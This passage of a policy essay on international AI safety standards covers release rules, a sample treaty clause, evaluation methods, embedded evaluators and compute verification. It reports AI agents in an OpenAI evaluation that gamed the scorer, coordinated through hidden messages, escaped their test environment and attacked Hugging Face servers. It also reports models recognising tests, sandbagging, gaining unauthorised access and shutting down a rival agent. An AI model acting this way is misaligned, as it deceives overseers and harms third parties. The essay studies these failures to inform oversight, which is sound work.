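Those two parts attract most of the criticism. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to a model of the world, and that the physical world is too complicated to model well enough. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, the agents got out of their test environment through an unknown flaw in a software server. If OpenAI had proved that they could not escape, using a description of how the server was meant to work, the proof would have been correct but the agents would still have escaped.

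Dickson's objection is weaker for software alone. A proof about the server's actual code might have exposed the flaw. The objection is much stronger for a general assistant, because no one can write down every way its advice might hurt somebody.

Since 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, aimed at uses such as running electricity grids. AI systems have become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check. This makes the proof easier to produce, but the world model and the specification are still hard to produce. For now, a standard could accept a guarantee as evidence about one component, such as a pump or a server, within a wider safety case.

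### When the rule applies

The attack on Hugging Face is a good test case for a rule that applies only at release. Two researchers from METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research visited OpenAI for a total of six days. They found that OpenAI had been running the agents that carried out the attack in an internal evaluation called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI said it had not meant for production. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. OpenAI had turned off Sol's cyber filters for the test.

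An estimated 30–40% of ExploitGym's targets cannot be exploited in the way the task demands. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat the automatic scorer. They discovered they could leave each other messages on a server that supplied software packages, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the scorer worked, though they recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks.

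OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces the behaviour to training. On 8 May an agent in a training run could not open the files it needed for a spreadsheet task, so it tried to reach the internet by attacking the package server. It failed, but by 26 May other agents had succeeded, and an internal team noticed around that time. An alert on 27 June led staff to a later evaluation, which they decided not to stop. The attack began two weeks later, and the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. METR could not check the training history because its agreement with OpenAI excluded training.

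A rule that covers only released models would therefore have missed the model that did most of the damage. Current law has the same gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the EU's duties to report serious incidents begin once a developer places a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with this one. China's rules for services offered to the public have a similar limit. GPT-5.6 Sol might have passed a release test, because customers get a version with its safeguards turned on. OpenAI says its production guardrails would have detected the incident.

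A rule that applies before internal use would cover more. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes an earlier METR report on agents that companies use internally. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping test environments, making up results or trying to cover their tracks. But the rule would have covered the Hugging Face attack only if "use" includes testing, and in that case the developer would need test results before it could run the test. A better solution is a separate containment rule that the developer must meet before the first dangerous test.

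The problem began during training, so a rule for that stage might have stopped it. Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators includes checkpoints during training that take effect when a model shows specified dangerous capabilities. ControlAI's *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025) calls for a regulator to license developers "before, during, and after development". In OpenAI's case, a duty to stop and report any unauthorised internet access would have applied in May, but it would have worked only if the team that noticed had told someone with the power to stop the run. OpenAI says that in early July, leaders responsible for incident response still didn't grasp the significance of the agents' message board.

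Before training, a developer can only describe its plans, such as how much compute it will use, how it will contain the model and what results would make it stop. This is enough for a notice but not for a safety case.

Rules that apply earlier in development are more burdensome because they affect experiments that might never leave the laboratory and bring inspectors closer to trade secrets. The drafters can reduce this burden by adding duties in stages: a notice before training, containment and reporting during training and testing, and a full safety case before deployment. Companies can pause between stages. Anthropic, for example, is delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

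### Why "beneficial" is harder to agree on

The US and China already name many of the same dangers. The IDAIS statement relies on red lines that its scientists drew up in Beijing in March 2024. Under these red lines, no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its designers or regulators about any of this.

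TC260's framework covers many of the same topics. It warns that models may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities and refuse instructions. It mentions models that broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems to improve their scores. It also says that AI is beginning to improve itself, and that the speed and direction of progress might escape human control. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, said in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and prioritise them.

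The framework is also much broader than the scientists' list. It includes false answers, bias, unlawful content, leaks of personal data and emotional dependence on robots. It even counts other countries' export controls as a safety risk, because they can cut off the supply of chips and software. In Amodei's plan, withholding advanced chips from China helps make AI development safer. The two sides could sign a ban on self-replicating AI without settling this disagreement, but they could hardly agree on a complete list of what makes AI safe.

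Requiring AI to be beneficial would bring in many more disagreements, because countries use similar slogans but the details depend on each country's laws and values. China's foreign ministry wants to "develop AI for good and for all", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The UK wants the public to be confident that AI is "a force for good, not harm", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). But a chatbot that refuses to discuss a banned political subject may be obeying the law in one country and failing its users in another. SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026) describes a Chinese guideline on ethical AI that extends to automated decisions, content labels and intellectual property.

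Governments can agree to prevent a catastrophe without agreeing on much else, because almost all of them would rank it among the worst outcomes. To agree that a system is beneficial, they have to weigh gains for some people against losses for others. A model that makes hospitals cheaper to run may also put clerks out of work, and governments will differ on how much those job losses matter.

Combining the two tests could also weaken the safety test. Suppose a model brings benefits worth 100 a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that does 5,000 worth of harm. The expected loss is 50 a year, so the model would pass a test of net benefit, even though it would fail a rule that capped the yearly chance of disaster at 0.1%. The cap should therefore apply however large the benefits are.

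The drafters could limit the international standard to catastrophic risks and leave benefits to each state. They could also require developers to publish what benefits they expect from a system and for whom, without making approval depend on these claims. Buyers and governments could check the claims later. How to share AI's benefits more fairly is a question for negotiations between states rather than for model evaluations.

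### Whether a strict standard would amount to a ban

In a late November 2026 letter to the British government on AI's growing risks, the AI Security Institute warned that today's safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be good enough for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). The institute believes, with high uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

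This warning about evidence is strongest for systems that do not exist yet. Under a strict standard, a weak model could still pass because it lacks dangerous abilities. A leading model of today might pass for a limited use, such as Heron's hospital work, but fail as an open-weight release. A substantially more capable system would fail any standard that demanded high confidence because, on the institute's account, its developer would have no reliable evidence to offer. A strict standard would therefore ban the next generation of systems for now.

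Unlike the halt that Scher and colleagues propose, such a ban has no fixed compute ceiling, and a developer could end it for its own system by producing the evidence. But some of the evidence can only come from building and studying the system, so the rule would have to permit training and testing under containment. OpenAI's containment failed with a research model from mid-2026. The stronger the system, the more the standard would depend on containment that has not yet been shown to work.

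Governments should know about this effect before they sign. They may feel cheated if they wanted a safety test and no system passes it, or if they wanted a halt and officials relax the test to let a system through. The British government says the institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. The important detail will be what happens to a system when the evidence is inconclusive.

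### A sample clause

The following clause brings the choices together. The figure in it is only an example.

> 1. This article covers any AI model that (a) uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training or (b) reaches a capability level listed in Annex A.
> 2. A developer shall notify its national authority before training a model under 1(a), and as soon as it learns that a model falls under 1(b).
> 3. The developer shall train and test the model only in an environment that the authority has approved. It shall stop and report if the model gains access that the developer did not grant.
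> 4. Nobody may deploy the model, internally or externally, until the authority has accepted a safety case for the stated use and form of release. The case shall show that the yearly probability of each outcome in Annex B is below the limit in Annex C.
> 5. If the evidence is inconclusive, the authority shall reject the safety case.
> 6. Each member may set further conditions on benefits and content for its own market, if they apply equally to domestic and foreign models.

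Small changes to this text would change which systems pass, as five hypothetical cases can illustrate. The first two involve Heron, which has strong cyber abilities. There is good evidence for using it in hospitals on the company's own servers, and clear evidence that releasing its weights openly would be too dangerous. The third case is a research model that the company never means to release, and the fourth is a small model that another firm trained on Heron's outputs using far less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Both have abilities similar to Heron's, but the evidence about their safety is inconclusive. The fifth is a very large weather model with no dangerous abilities.

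| System | Clause as written | "And" instead of "or" in paragraph 1 | Rule applies only at release | No dangerous capability allowed | Inconclusive evidence counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron in hospitals | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Heron with open weights | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Research model | Testing only | Testing only | Not covered | Testing only | Passes |
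| Small copy of Heron's abilities | Fails | Not covered | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Large weather model | Passes | Not covered | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The one-word change from "or" to "and" exempts the small model from all testing. The same question came up over the US definition of dual-use foundation models. Future of Life Institute's *FLI response to NIST request for information* urged the US standards agency to use "or", so that the definition would include all the models of concern. The drawback of "or" is that the weather model's developer must also submit a safety case, though it can be short.

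The limit in Annex C matters as much as the wording. Suppose Heron's safety case supports a yearly probability of 1 in 20,000. Heron passes if the limit is 1 in 10,000 and fails if it is 1 in 100,000. Such figures would look more exact than they are, because developers have no record of AI catastrophes to calculate them from. The authority would rely heavily on expert judgement, and two national authorities could reach different numbers for the same model.

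For a system much stronger than today's, the exact limit would hardly matter, because the developer could not yet support any figure with confidence. The outcome would depend on Paragraph 5, which, as written, keeps the system in the laboratory. If the drafters reversed it, the developer could deploy the system until somebody showed that it was too dangerous.

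## Testing a system and judging how much a pass proves

Heron's safety case would rest largely on test results. Before other states can rely on these results, they need an agreed way of running the tests and some idea of how often a dangerous system will pass.

### From a claim to a result

Testers should start with a claim specific enough for a test to disprove. "Heron is safe against cyber misuse" is too vague. They can test the claim "With its safeguards off, Heron cannot break into a typical hospital's network" once they have built such a network and decided how many attempts Heron gets. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide to automated tests from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends defining in advance what a test measures and what it leaves out. Testers can also preregister the whole plan by having it reviewed and approved before they receive the model,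 which makes it much harder for anyone to change the pass mark after seeing the score.

The developer and the testers also have to agree on how much access the testers get.

| Access | What the testers get | What they can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The model's answers to their inputs | What an ordinary user could obtain |
| Safeguards off | The same model without its filters | What a thief, or a user who defeats the filters, could obtain |
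| Internal | The model's reasoning records and inner workings | Some signs that it is hiding abilities or recognises a test |
| Employee-like | Staff, training records and incident logs as well | Whether the developer's whole safety argument holds |

The testers then try to draw out the system's full ability, which they call elicitation. A model may fail a task only because the instructions were unclear or it ran out of time, and a determined attacker would keep adjusting both. NAAIMES recommends splitting the tasks into separate sets. With 200 tasks, testers might study 4 closely, use 146 to improve their instructions and settings, and save 50 for the final score. If they also tuned the instructions on the final 50, the score would partly reflect how well the instructions suited those particular tasks.

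The number of attempts matters too. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that breaks into a network 5% of the time has a 40% chance of getting in at least once in ten attempts. A regulator worried about attackers should look at the 40% figure.

Scoring is simple when a program can check whether Heron got into the network, but harder when somebody has to judge whether a written answer would help a criminal. Testers often give this job to another AI model, because human graders are slow and expensive. NAAIMES recommends comparing the AI judge's grades with human ones on a sample. It also recommends reading the records of test runs, since a model can score well by cheating, for example by finding a solution left in the test environment.

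A second team should then repeat the test with the same code, settings and version of the model. Finally, the testers report how uncertain the result is. If a model fails in all of *n* independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). After 50 failed break-ins, Heron's success rate could be as high as about 6%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts without a success, and the result would apply only to attacks like those in the test.

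### What happened when governments tested the same models

The network behind the guide began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China is not a member. The members have run three joint exercises, mainly to improve their methods rather than to decide whether any model was safe.

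Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes a pilot in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model. On a set of school mathematics problems, the US measured 96.4% correct answers, the UK 94.8% and Singapore 89.9%. The institutes shared their code and records and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answers differently. After this was fixed, Singapore's score was 96.2%.

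A difference like this could decide whether a model gets a certificate. Under a rule covering every model that scored 95% or more, Singapore would have exempted Llama at first and covered it after the correction. The UK's result would have been just below 95%, with a margin of error of ±0.6 points.

The three also ran a reading test in which some of the questions had no answer. The US scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and the UK at 73.3. The teams had deliberately written different instructions, and the Americans had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving the prompt. Each score was correct for its own method, so debugging could not reconcile them. An agreement would have to specify how much effort testers should put into getting the best performance from a model.

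For the next exercise, in February 2025, the network tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages from English to Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that members translated over 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The safeguards usually performed slightly worse in other languages, with results within about 10–15% of those in English. In several languages, including Mandarin and Malay, a model sometimes gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions.

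The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that automated grades looked fairly similar across languages, but human reviewers disagreed with them in several, especially ones with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The human grades were imperfect too, because most languages had few reviewers and some reviewers changed their minds when they saw the same answer again.

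The network also ran cybersecurity tests in this exercise, including 130,000 runs on a French set of tasks. This time the members agreed on the prompts and software beforehand, which made the results quicker to review.

The third exercise tested agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. The participants listed in Seah, Zheng and colleagues' *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) do not include the US. They gave two models simulated tools and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly fraudulent. Others were innocent but contained a hidden malicious instruction or risked leaking private information. One model behaved safely in 46% of tasks on average and the other in 23%. An agent could also fail by refusing an innocent task or being unable to finish it, so these figures partly measure competence.

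The exercise also tested two AI judges. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that they disagreed with human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases. The judges were usually more lenient. In one task, an agent was asked to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classed the request as innocent. People also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

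With 156 tasks, a measured rate of 46% has a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Seah and colleagues therefore treat small differences between languages with caution. A certificate that depended on a difference of a few points would need many more tasks.

### What the institutes agree on

In February 2026 the network published a list of points on which its members agree. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they agree that testers should:

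- state the purpose of a test before running it
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat them
- match the effort spent on elicitation to that purpose
- check the quality of the results
- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings understandable to non-specialists
- give estimates of uncertainty and make the test realistic
- consider different languages and cultures

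The members did not settle whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm, what to prioritise when money is short, which details to keep secret, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test whole systems and not just models. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, called the result a "preliminary consensus" and said its AI centre would continue to advocate for US interests.

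The July 2026 guide is more detailed but deliberately narrow. NAAIMES excludes the interpretation of results, attempts to defeat safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and most problems specific to testing agents. A conformity rule would need to cover all of these. The drafters of an agreement could take most of their testing procedure from the network but would have to decide for themselves what score is good enough. The network plans to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

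They would also have to persuade China. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) argues that, from Beijing's perspective, an evaluation system built around American companies' closed models cannot be separated from those companies' interests. Dong, who works at Tsinghua University, wants third parties to run tests that others can repeat, and rival states to design the checks together. The pilot is a useful precedent because the three institutes could compare code line by line, but it was an easy case because anyone could download the model and the questions were public.

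### How a dangerous system can pass

Weak elicitation is the simplest explanation. In the cybersecurity part of the agent exercise, the models ran into faults in the test computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. They could still have solved these tasks in other ways, but UK AISI warns that the faults may have lowered the scores. Anthropic had the same difficulty when it tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could choose the best moments for harmful actions. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* recounts that the elicitation was too weak for the company to have much confidence in the result, and that it had no other test to use.

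A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In the agent exercise, one model made up personal data for a fake identity and then warned that people should use "such simulations" responsibly. The testers saw at least two such cases in English for one model and five for the other. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A model might recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers do not yet have a good way to measure how often this happens.

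OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about the test itself obeyed warnings more often in real use than in similar test cases, although one might expect models to behave better when they know that someone is watching. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. The scores therefore helped to rank the models, but they were a poor guide to how often each one would misbehave, which is what a conformity rule with a fixed limit depends on.

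Deliberate underperformance, or "sandbagging", would be worse. According to the *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points to evidence that some models have begun to do this in safety tests. Anthropic looked for sandbagging in 1,000 randomly sampled records of dangerous-capability tests on Opus 4.6. The company thinks a model that sandbagged would probably mention it in its written reasoning. Mowshowitz doubts this will remain true, particularly for the most dangerous models.

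Developers can also train a model to pass a particular test, sometimes by accident. If the questions or similar ones appear in the training data, the model's score will improve more than its behaviour does. Christiano (2026), who was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until that year, argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that current training methods produce models that seek high scores. Penalising a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat less visibly.

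An agreed evaluation regime could make leaks of test questions or answers worse, because every developer would face the same tests and a pass would be worth a lot of money. NAAIMES recommends keeping questions or answers private to prevent this. But a foreign government that cannot see the questions has less reason to trust the result. As a compromise, each state could write some of the secret questions, and the states could publish old ones as they replace them.

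Finally, updates and new tools can change a system after it passes, and even the same weights can perform differently when another company runs a compressed version to save money. Users also encounter the whole product, not just the model, as Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out. A certificate should therefore name the version, tools and safeguards that the testers examined. Verifiers then have to check that the deployed system is the same one.

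### Asking outsiders to judge the evidence

Because test scores can mislead in these ways, someone must judge the evidence as a whole. Anthropic did this for its own models in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It acknowledges that the models might have more hidden ability, and recognise tests more often, than it believes. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" in its February report to "low". In one experiment, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had shut down a competing agent.

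METR, the non-profit that also investigated the Hugging Face attack, reviewed this argument in October. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) questioned Anthropic's methods but agreed that the risk was low, as Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* notes.

The October review was fairly light, with the reviewers relying entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither. It also shared extensive other private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, this time from AI that speeds up AI research, but thought the models of 15 July might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning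 threshold. Under a treaty, this disagreement could decide whether new duties applied, even though both sides thought the models posed little danger. The November review also appeared 16 weeks after the date it covered, which is a long time in AI development.

### Evaluators inside the company

To speed up such reviews and give them better evidence, a company can let outside evaluators work on its premises. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models are off limits. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access:

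| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| 3 (METR) | Employee-like | Similar to tier 2 |

Evaluators in the upper two tiers can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it hides. METR's embedded team also does not share its work with METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

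Outside scrutiny has already helped in one case. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems because a faulty setup connected the tests to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 test records and found three incidents. While gathering records to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then searched roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious.

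The independence of embedded evaluators is harder to judge. METR takes no money from Anthropic or other AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. It relies on donors and public bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and Reuters reported that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Some critics see the same conflicts of interest as in private accounting and want governments to do the reviews instead.

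Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners who work inside large banks, though it admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that regulators send the bank examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR. Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators. In an international regime, a public authority could choose the evaluators and pay them from a fee on all developers, so that no company could replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one.

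### How many dangerous systems get through

Even careful testers will make mistakes. Their effect depends on three quantities: the share of submitted systems that are dangerous (*d*), the share of dangerous systems that the test catches (*c*), and the share of safe systems that it wrongly fails (*f*). The share of passing systems that are dangerous is then

*d*(1 − *c*) / [*d*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*)]

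For example, a test might catch 80% of dangerous systems and wrongly fail 5% of safe ones. If developers submit 100 systems and 10 are dangerous, then on average 2 dangerous systems and 85.5 safe ones pass. So 2 of the 87.5 passing systems, or about 2.3%, are dangerous.

If half of the dangerous systems recognised the test and hid their abilities, the catch rate would fall from 80% to 40%. Six of the systems that passed would be dangerous, or about 6.6%, and the certificates would not show that the catch rate had fallen.

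The result also depends on how many of the systems tested are dangerous. With the original 80% catch rate but 30 dangerous systems among the 100, about 8.3% of the systems that passed would be dangerous. As AI becomes more capable, a larger share of new systems may be dangerous, and a pass on the same test would then be weaker evidence of safety.

Nobody knows the catch rate, because nobody has a complete list of dangerous systems to compare with the results. Testers could estimate it by secretly training a hidden fault into some models and counting how many of those models a second team detects. The estimate might be too high if natural faults are harder to find than planted ones.

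The table shows what further checks could add to the first example. It assumes that a second test is as good as the first, that monitoring exposes half of the remaining dangerous systems within a year, and that updates and new tools make 3% of the safe systems dangerous each year. The last two rows leave out monitoring.

| Checks | Dangerous systems in use | Safe systems in use | Share dangerous |
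|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 2.0 | 85.5 | 2.3% |
| One test, 40% catch rate | 6.0 | 85.5 | 6.6% |
| Two fully independent tests | 0.4 | 81.2 | 0.5% |
| Two tests, half of the missed systems can fool both | 1.2 | 81.2 | 1.5% |
| One test and a year of monitoring | 1.0 | 85.5 | 1.2% |
| One test, after a year of changes | 4.6 | 82.9 | 5.2% |
| The same, with a new test after a year | 0.9 | 78.8 | 1.1% |

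A second test helps most if it differs from the first. Another team running the same code might catch a mistake like the one in Singapore's answer limits, but it would miss the same dangerous systems if the test itself could not detect them. The second team should use different tasks and, where possible, a different method, such as examining the model's inner workings. However, requiring two passes raises the number of safe systems that wrongly fail from 4.5 to about 8.8.

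Monitoring after release can reveal behaviour that no tester thought to look for, because real users do things that testers do not. It also avoids artificial test settings. But it finds a dangerous system only after people have started using it. This delay may be acceptable for a model that sometimes leaks private data, since the developer can withdraw it and fix the fault, but monitoring would be a poor defence against a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

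Expiry dates deal with change by requiring a new test. Without one, the dangerous share in the example rises from 2.3% to 5.2% in a year and to nearly 11% after three. Retesting after a year lowers it to 1.1%, but only if the new test can catch the systems that the old one missed. If the two systems that the old test missed could also pass the new one, the share would be about 3.1%.

Certificates should lapse when the developer makes a major change, such as further training or access to powerful new tools, as well as on their expiry date, because a single update can change a model overnight. Each annual round would wrongly fail about four safe systems that hospitals or businesses already relied on, so their developers would need a quick appeal with fresh tasks and different testers.

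## Verifying that no untested system is built or used

Before hospitals in Country B rely on Heron, their government needs to know that the company's servers are running the version that passed, and that nobody in Country A is building or using a stronger, untested model. Verifiers can check the first by comparing the version that passed with the one on the servers, since the developer shows them both. The second is harder to check because they have to rule out the existence of a model that nobody has disclosed.

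The EU, the US and China already expect some developers to report on their own models, but self-reporting does not replace outside oversight, as the UN's *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) points out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker of the US research organisation RAND and colleagues, breaks the problem into four parts. Verifiers should confirm that:

- the developer's account of its declared work is accurate
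- the declared models, data and code meet the rules
- known data centres are not doing large amounts of undeclared work
- nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of AI chips

Good tests can show whether declared models meet the rules, but they can't cover systems that verifiers haven't seen. A state that wants to cheat will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught. If verifiers have a 90% chance of catching a violation by each of three routes and a 30% chance by the fourth, the state will use the fourth, and verifiers will catch it only about 30% of the time.

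In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute assume that the cheater is a government with billions of dollars to spend and full physical access to its own chips. Methods that would stop a company from cheating may fail against such a government.

### Is the model in use the one that passed?

Verifiers can check whether two models are the same by comparing their cryptographic fingerprints, or "hashes". A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one number in the file gives a different one. Nobody can work back from the string to the file, so the company can hand over Heron's hash without revealing its weights. Testers record the hash when they evaluate Heron, and verifiers later compare it with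 the hash of the model on the hospital servers.

The comparison is only as trustworthy as the computer that makes it. The company's own servers could report Heron's hash while running something else. Scher and Thiergart would therefore use a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a chip that protects the data inside it even from the chip's owner. The check would work roughly like this:

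1. The company and the testers both read and approve the program that will run.
2. The company loads its weights in encrypted form, and the testers do the same with their secret questions.
3. The chip runs only the approved program and computes the hash of the weights and code.
4. It signs the result with a private key, a secret number stored in the chip, which shows outsiders where the result came from.
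5. When Heron goes into service, similar hardware produces another signed hash, and the verifiers check that the two match.

The weights stay hidden from the testers and the test questions from the company. An article in Lawfare argues that the US and China could use this kind of computing to check each other's compliance without revealing their secrets. The approved program also has to limit its output, perhaps to a single "pass" or "fail", because a longer answer could carry stolen information.

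The UK AI Security Institute has tried such hardware in a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. Scher and Thiergart consider the problem mostly solved in principle and expect a usable version to take one to four years to develop.

Their main doubt is about security. Nvidia's H100 chip has a trusted execution environment, but Nvidia did not design it to withstand advanced physical attacks. Anyone who extracted the chip's private key could sign false results. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in security technologies of this type made by Intel and AMD. The method may already be good enough to check a company, but probably not for the US and China to check each other.

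Requiring an exact hash match can also be too strict. Developers often adjust a model between outside testing and release, and even a harmless correction changes the hash. A secure audit trail of each change to the weights and code could show that the new version differs only slightly from the tested one.

Verifiers can do some checking without special hardware, either by repeating the tests through Heron's public interface and comparing the scores, or by sending inspectors to watch the original evaluation. However, a public interface gives no access to models that the company uses only internally, and a dishonest company might recognise the testers' questions and route those questions to a safer model.

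A matching hash shows what one server was running at one moment. To cover other times and other servers, verifiers need continuous records. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes network taps, which are devices that copy data as it passes between machines. The operator commits to its records before it knows which ones the verifiers will examine. The verifiers then check a random sample on computers with no outside connection. The records would link each step of a model's computation to a particular machine and time, so they could show that a data centre runs only approved models.

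Dong, the Tsinghua researcher, supports a similar idea. Tamper-evident records could show which model ran, which tools it used and what it did.

The drafters should decide early which claims they want to check. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by a group that builds verification tools, lists several, including that the deployed model has passed certain evaluations. Some of the group's tools can check many claims and others only one, so it wants companies and governments to tell it which claims matter most.

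None of this helps with copies that verifiers don't know about. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising solution is to keep the weights in a few closely monitored data centres and stop them from leaving. Heron's hospital service could work this way because the model runs only on the company's own servers, but an open-weight model could not.

### Keeping track of the chips

To show that no undeclared model exists, verifiers have to account for the hardware that could produce one. Chips are easier to track than the other ingredients of AI because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. Data and algorithms can fit on a small drive, and large amounts of electricity have many innocent uses.

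Scher and Thiergart would track AI chips rather than search for secret data centres. Few of the world's tens of thousands of data centres are likely to hold AI chips, and it is hard to tell from outside which ones do. But the most advanced AI chips come from fewer than 20 factories.

A simple system could begin with existing technology. Each state declares which data centres hold AI chips and how many. Inspectors visit, count the chips and check the serial numbers of a random sample. Between visits, cameras watch for anyone removing or swapping chips. An international registry records each new chip when it leaves the factory, each change of owner and the chip's destruction. Scher and Thiergart rate the registry and the inspections as highly feasible within a year.

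Chips could also report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delays would show roughly where it is. This would spare states many inspections, but the chips would need well-protected private keys. Scher and Thiergart estimate that development would take two to four years.

The hardest part is accounting for the chips already in use, because there are millions of them and nobody has kept a central record. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone. A registry that covered 99% of those chips would still miss about 40,000.

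The time that a secret training run would take is the total number of operations divided by the number of chips and the speed of each. Suppose a run needs 10²⁶ operations and a state has 50,000 undeclared chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is about 40% of an H100's maximum:

10²⁶ / (50,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 58 days

At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $1.5 billion, which the governments Scher and Thiergart have in mind could afford. If inspectors came twice a year, the whole run could fit between two visits, so the cameras and the registry matter more than the visits.

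States can look for hidden chips without the suspected state's permission, but they can learn less that way. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by the access they require. Some need little or no cooperation from the suspected state, some need its consent, and others work only if rules on advanced hardware are already in place. Satellites need no consent and can spot a large building under construction, but they may not be able to distinguish an AI data centre from another kind of data centre or a factory. Scher and Thiergart think searching for secret data centres may work if the concern is sites with more than 50,000 chips. The hypothetical run above is right at that limit.

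### Accounting for the work of known chips

A state could also do forbidden work in a known data centre. Compute accounting deals with this by comparing the total work the chips could have done with the work verifiers have confirmed.

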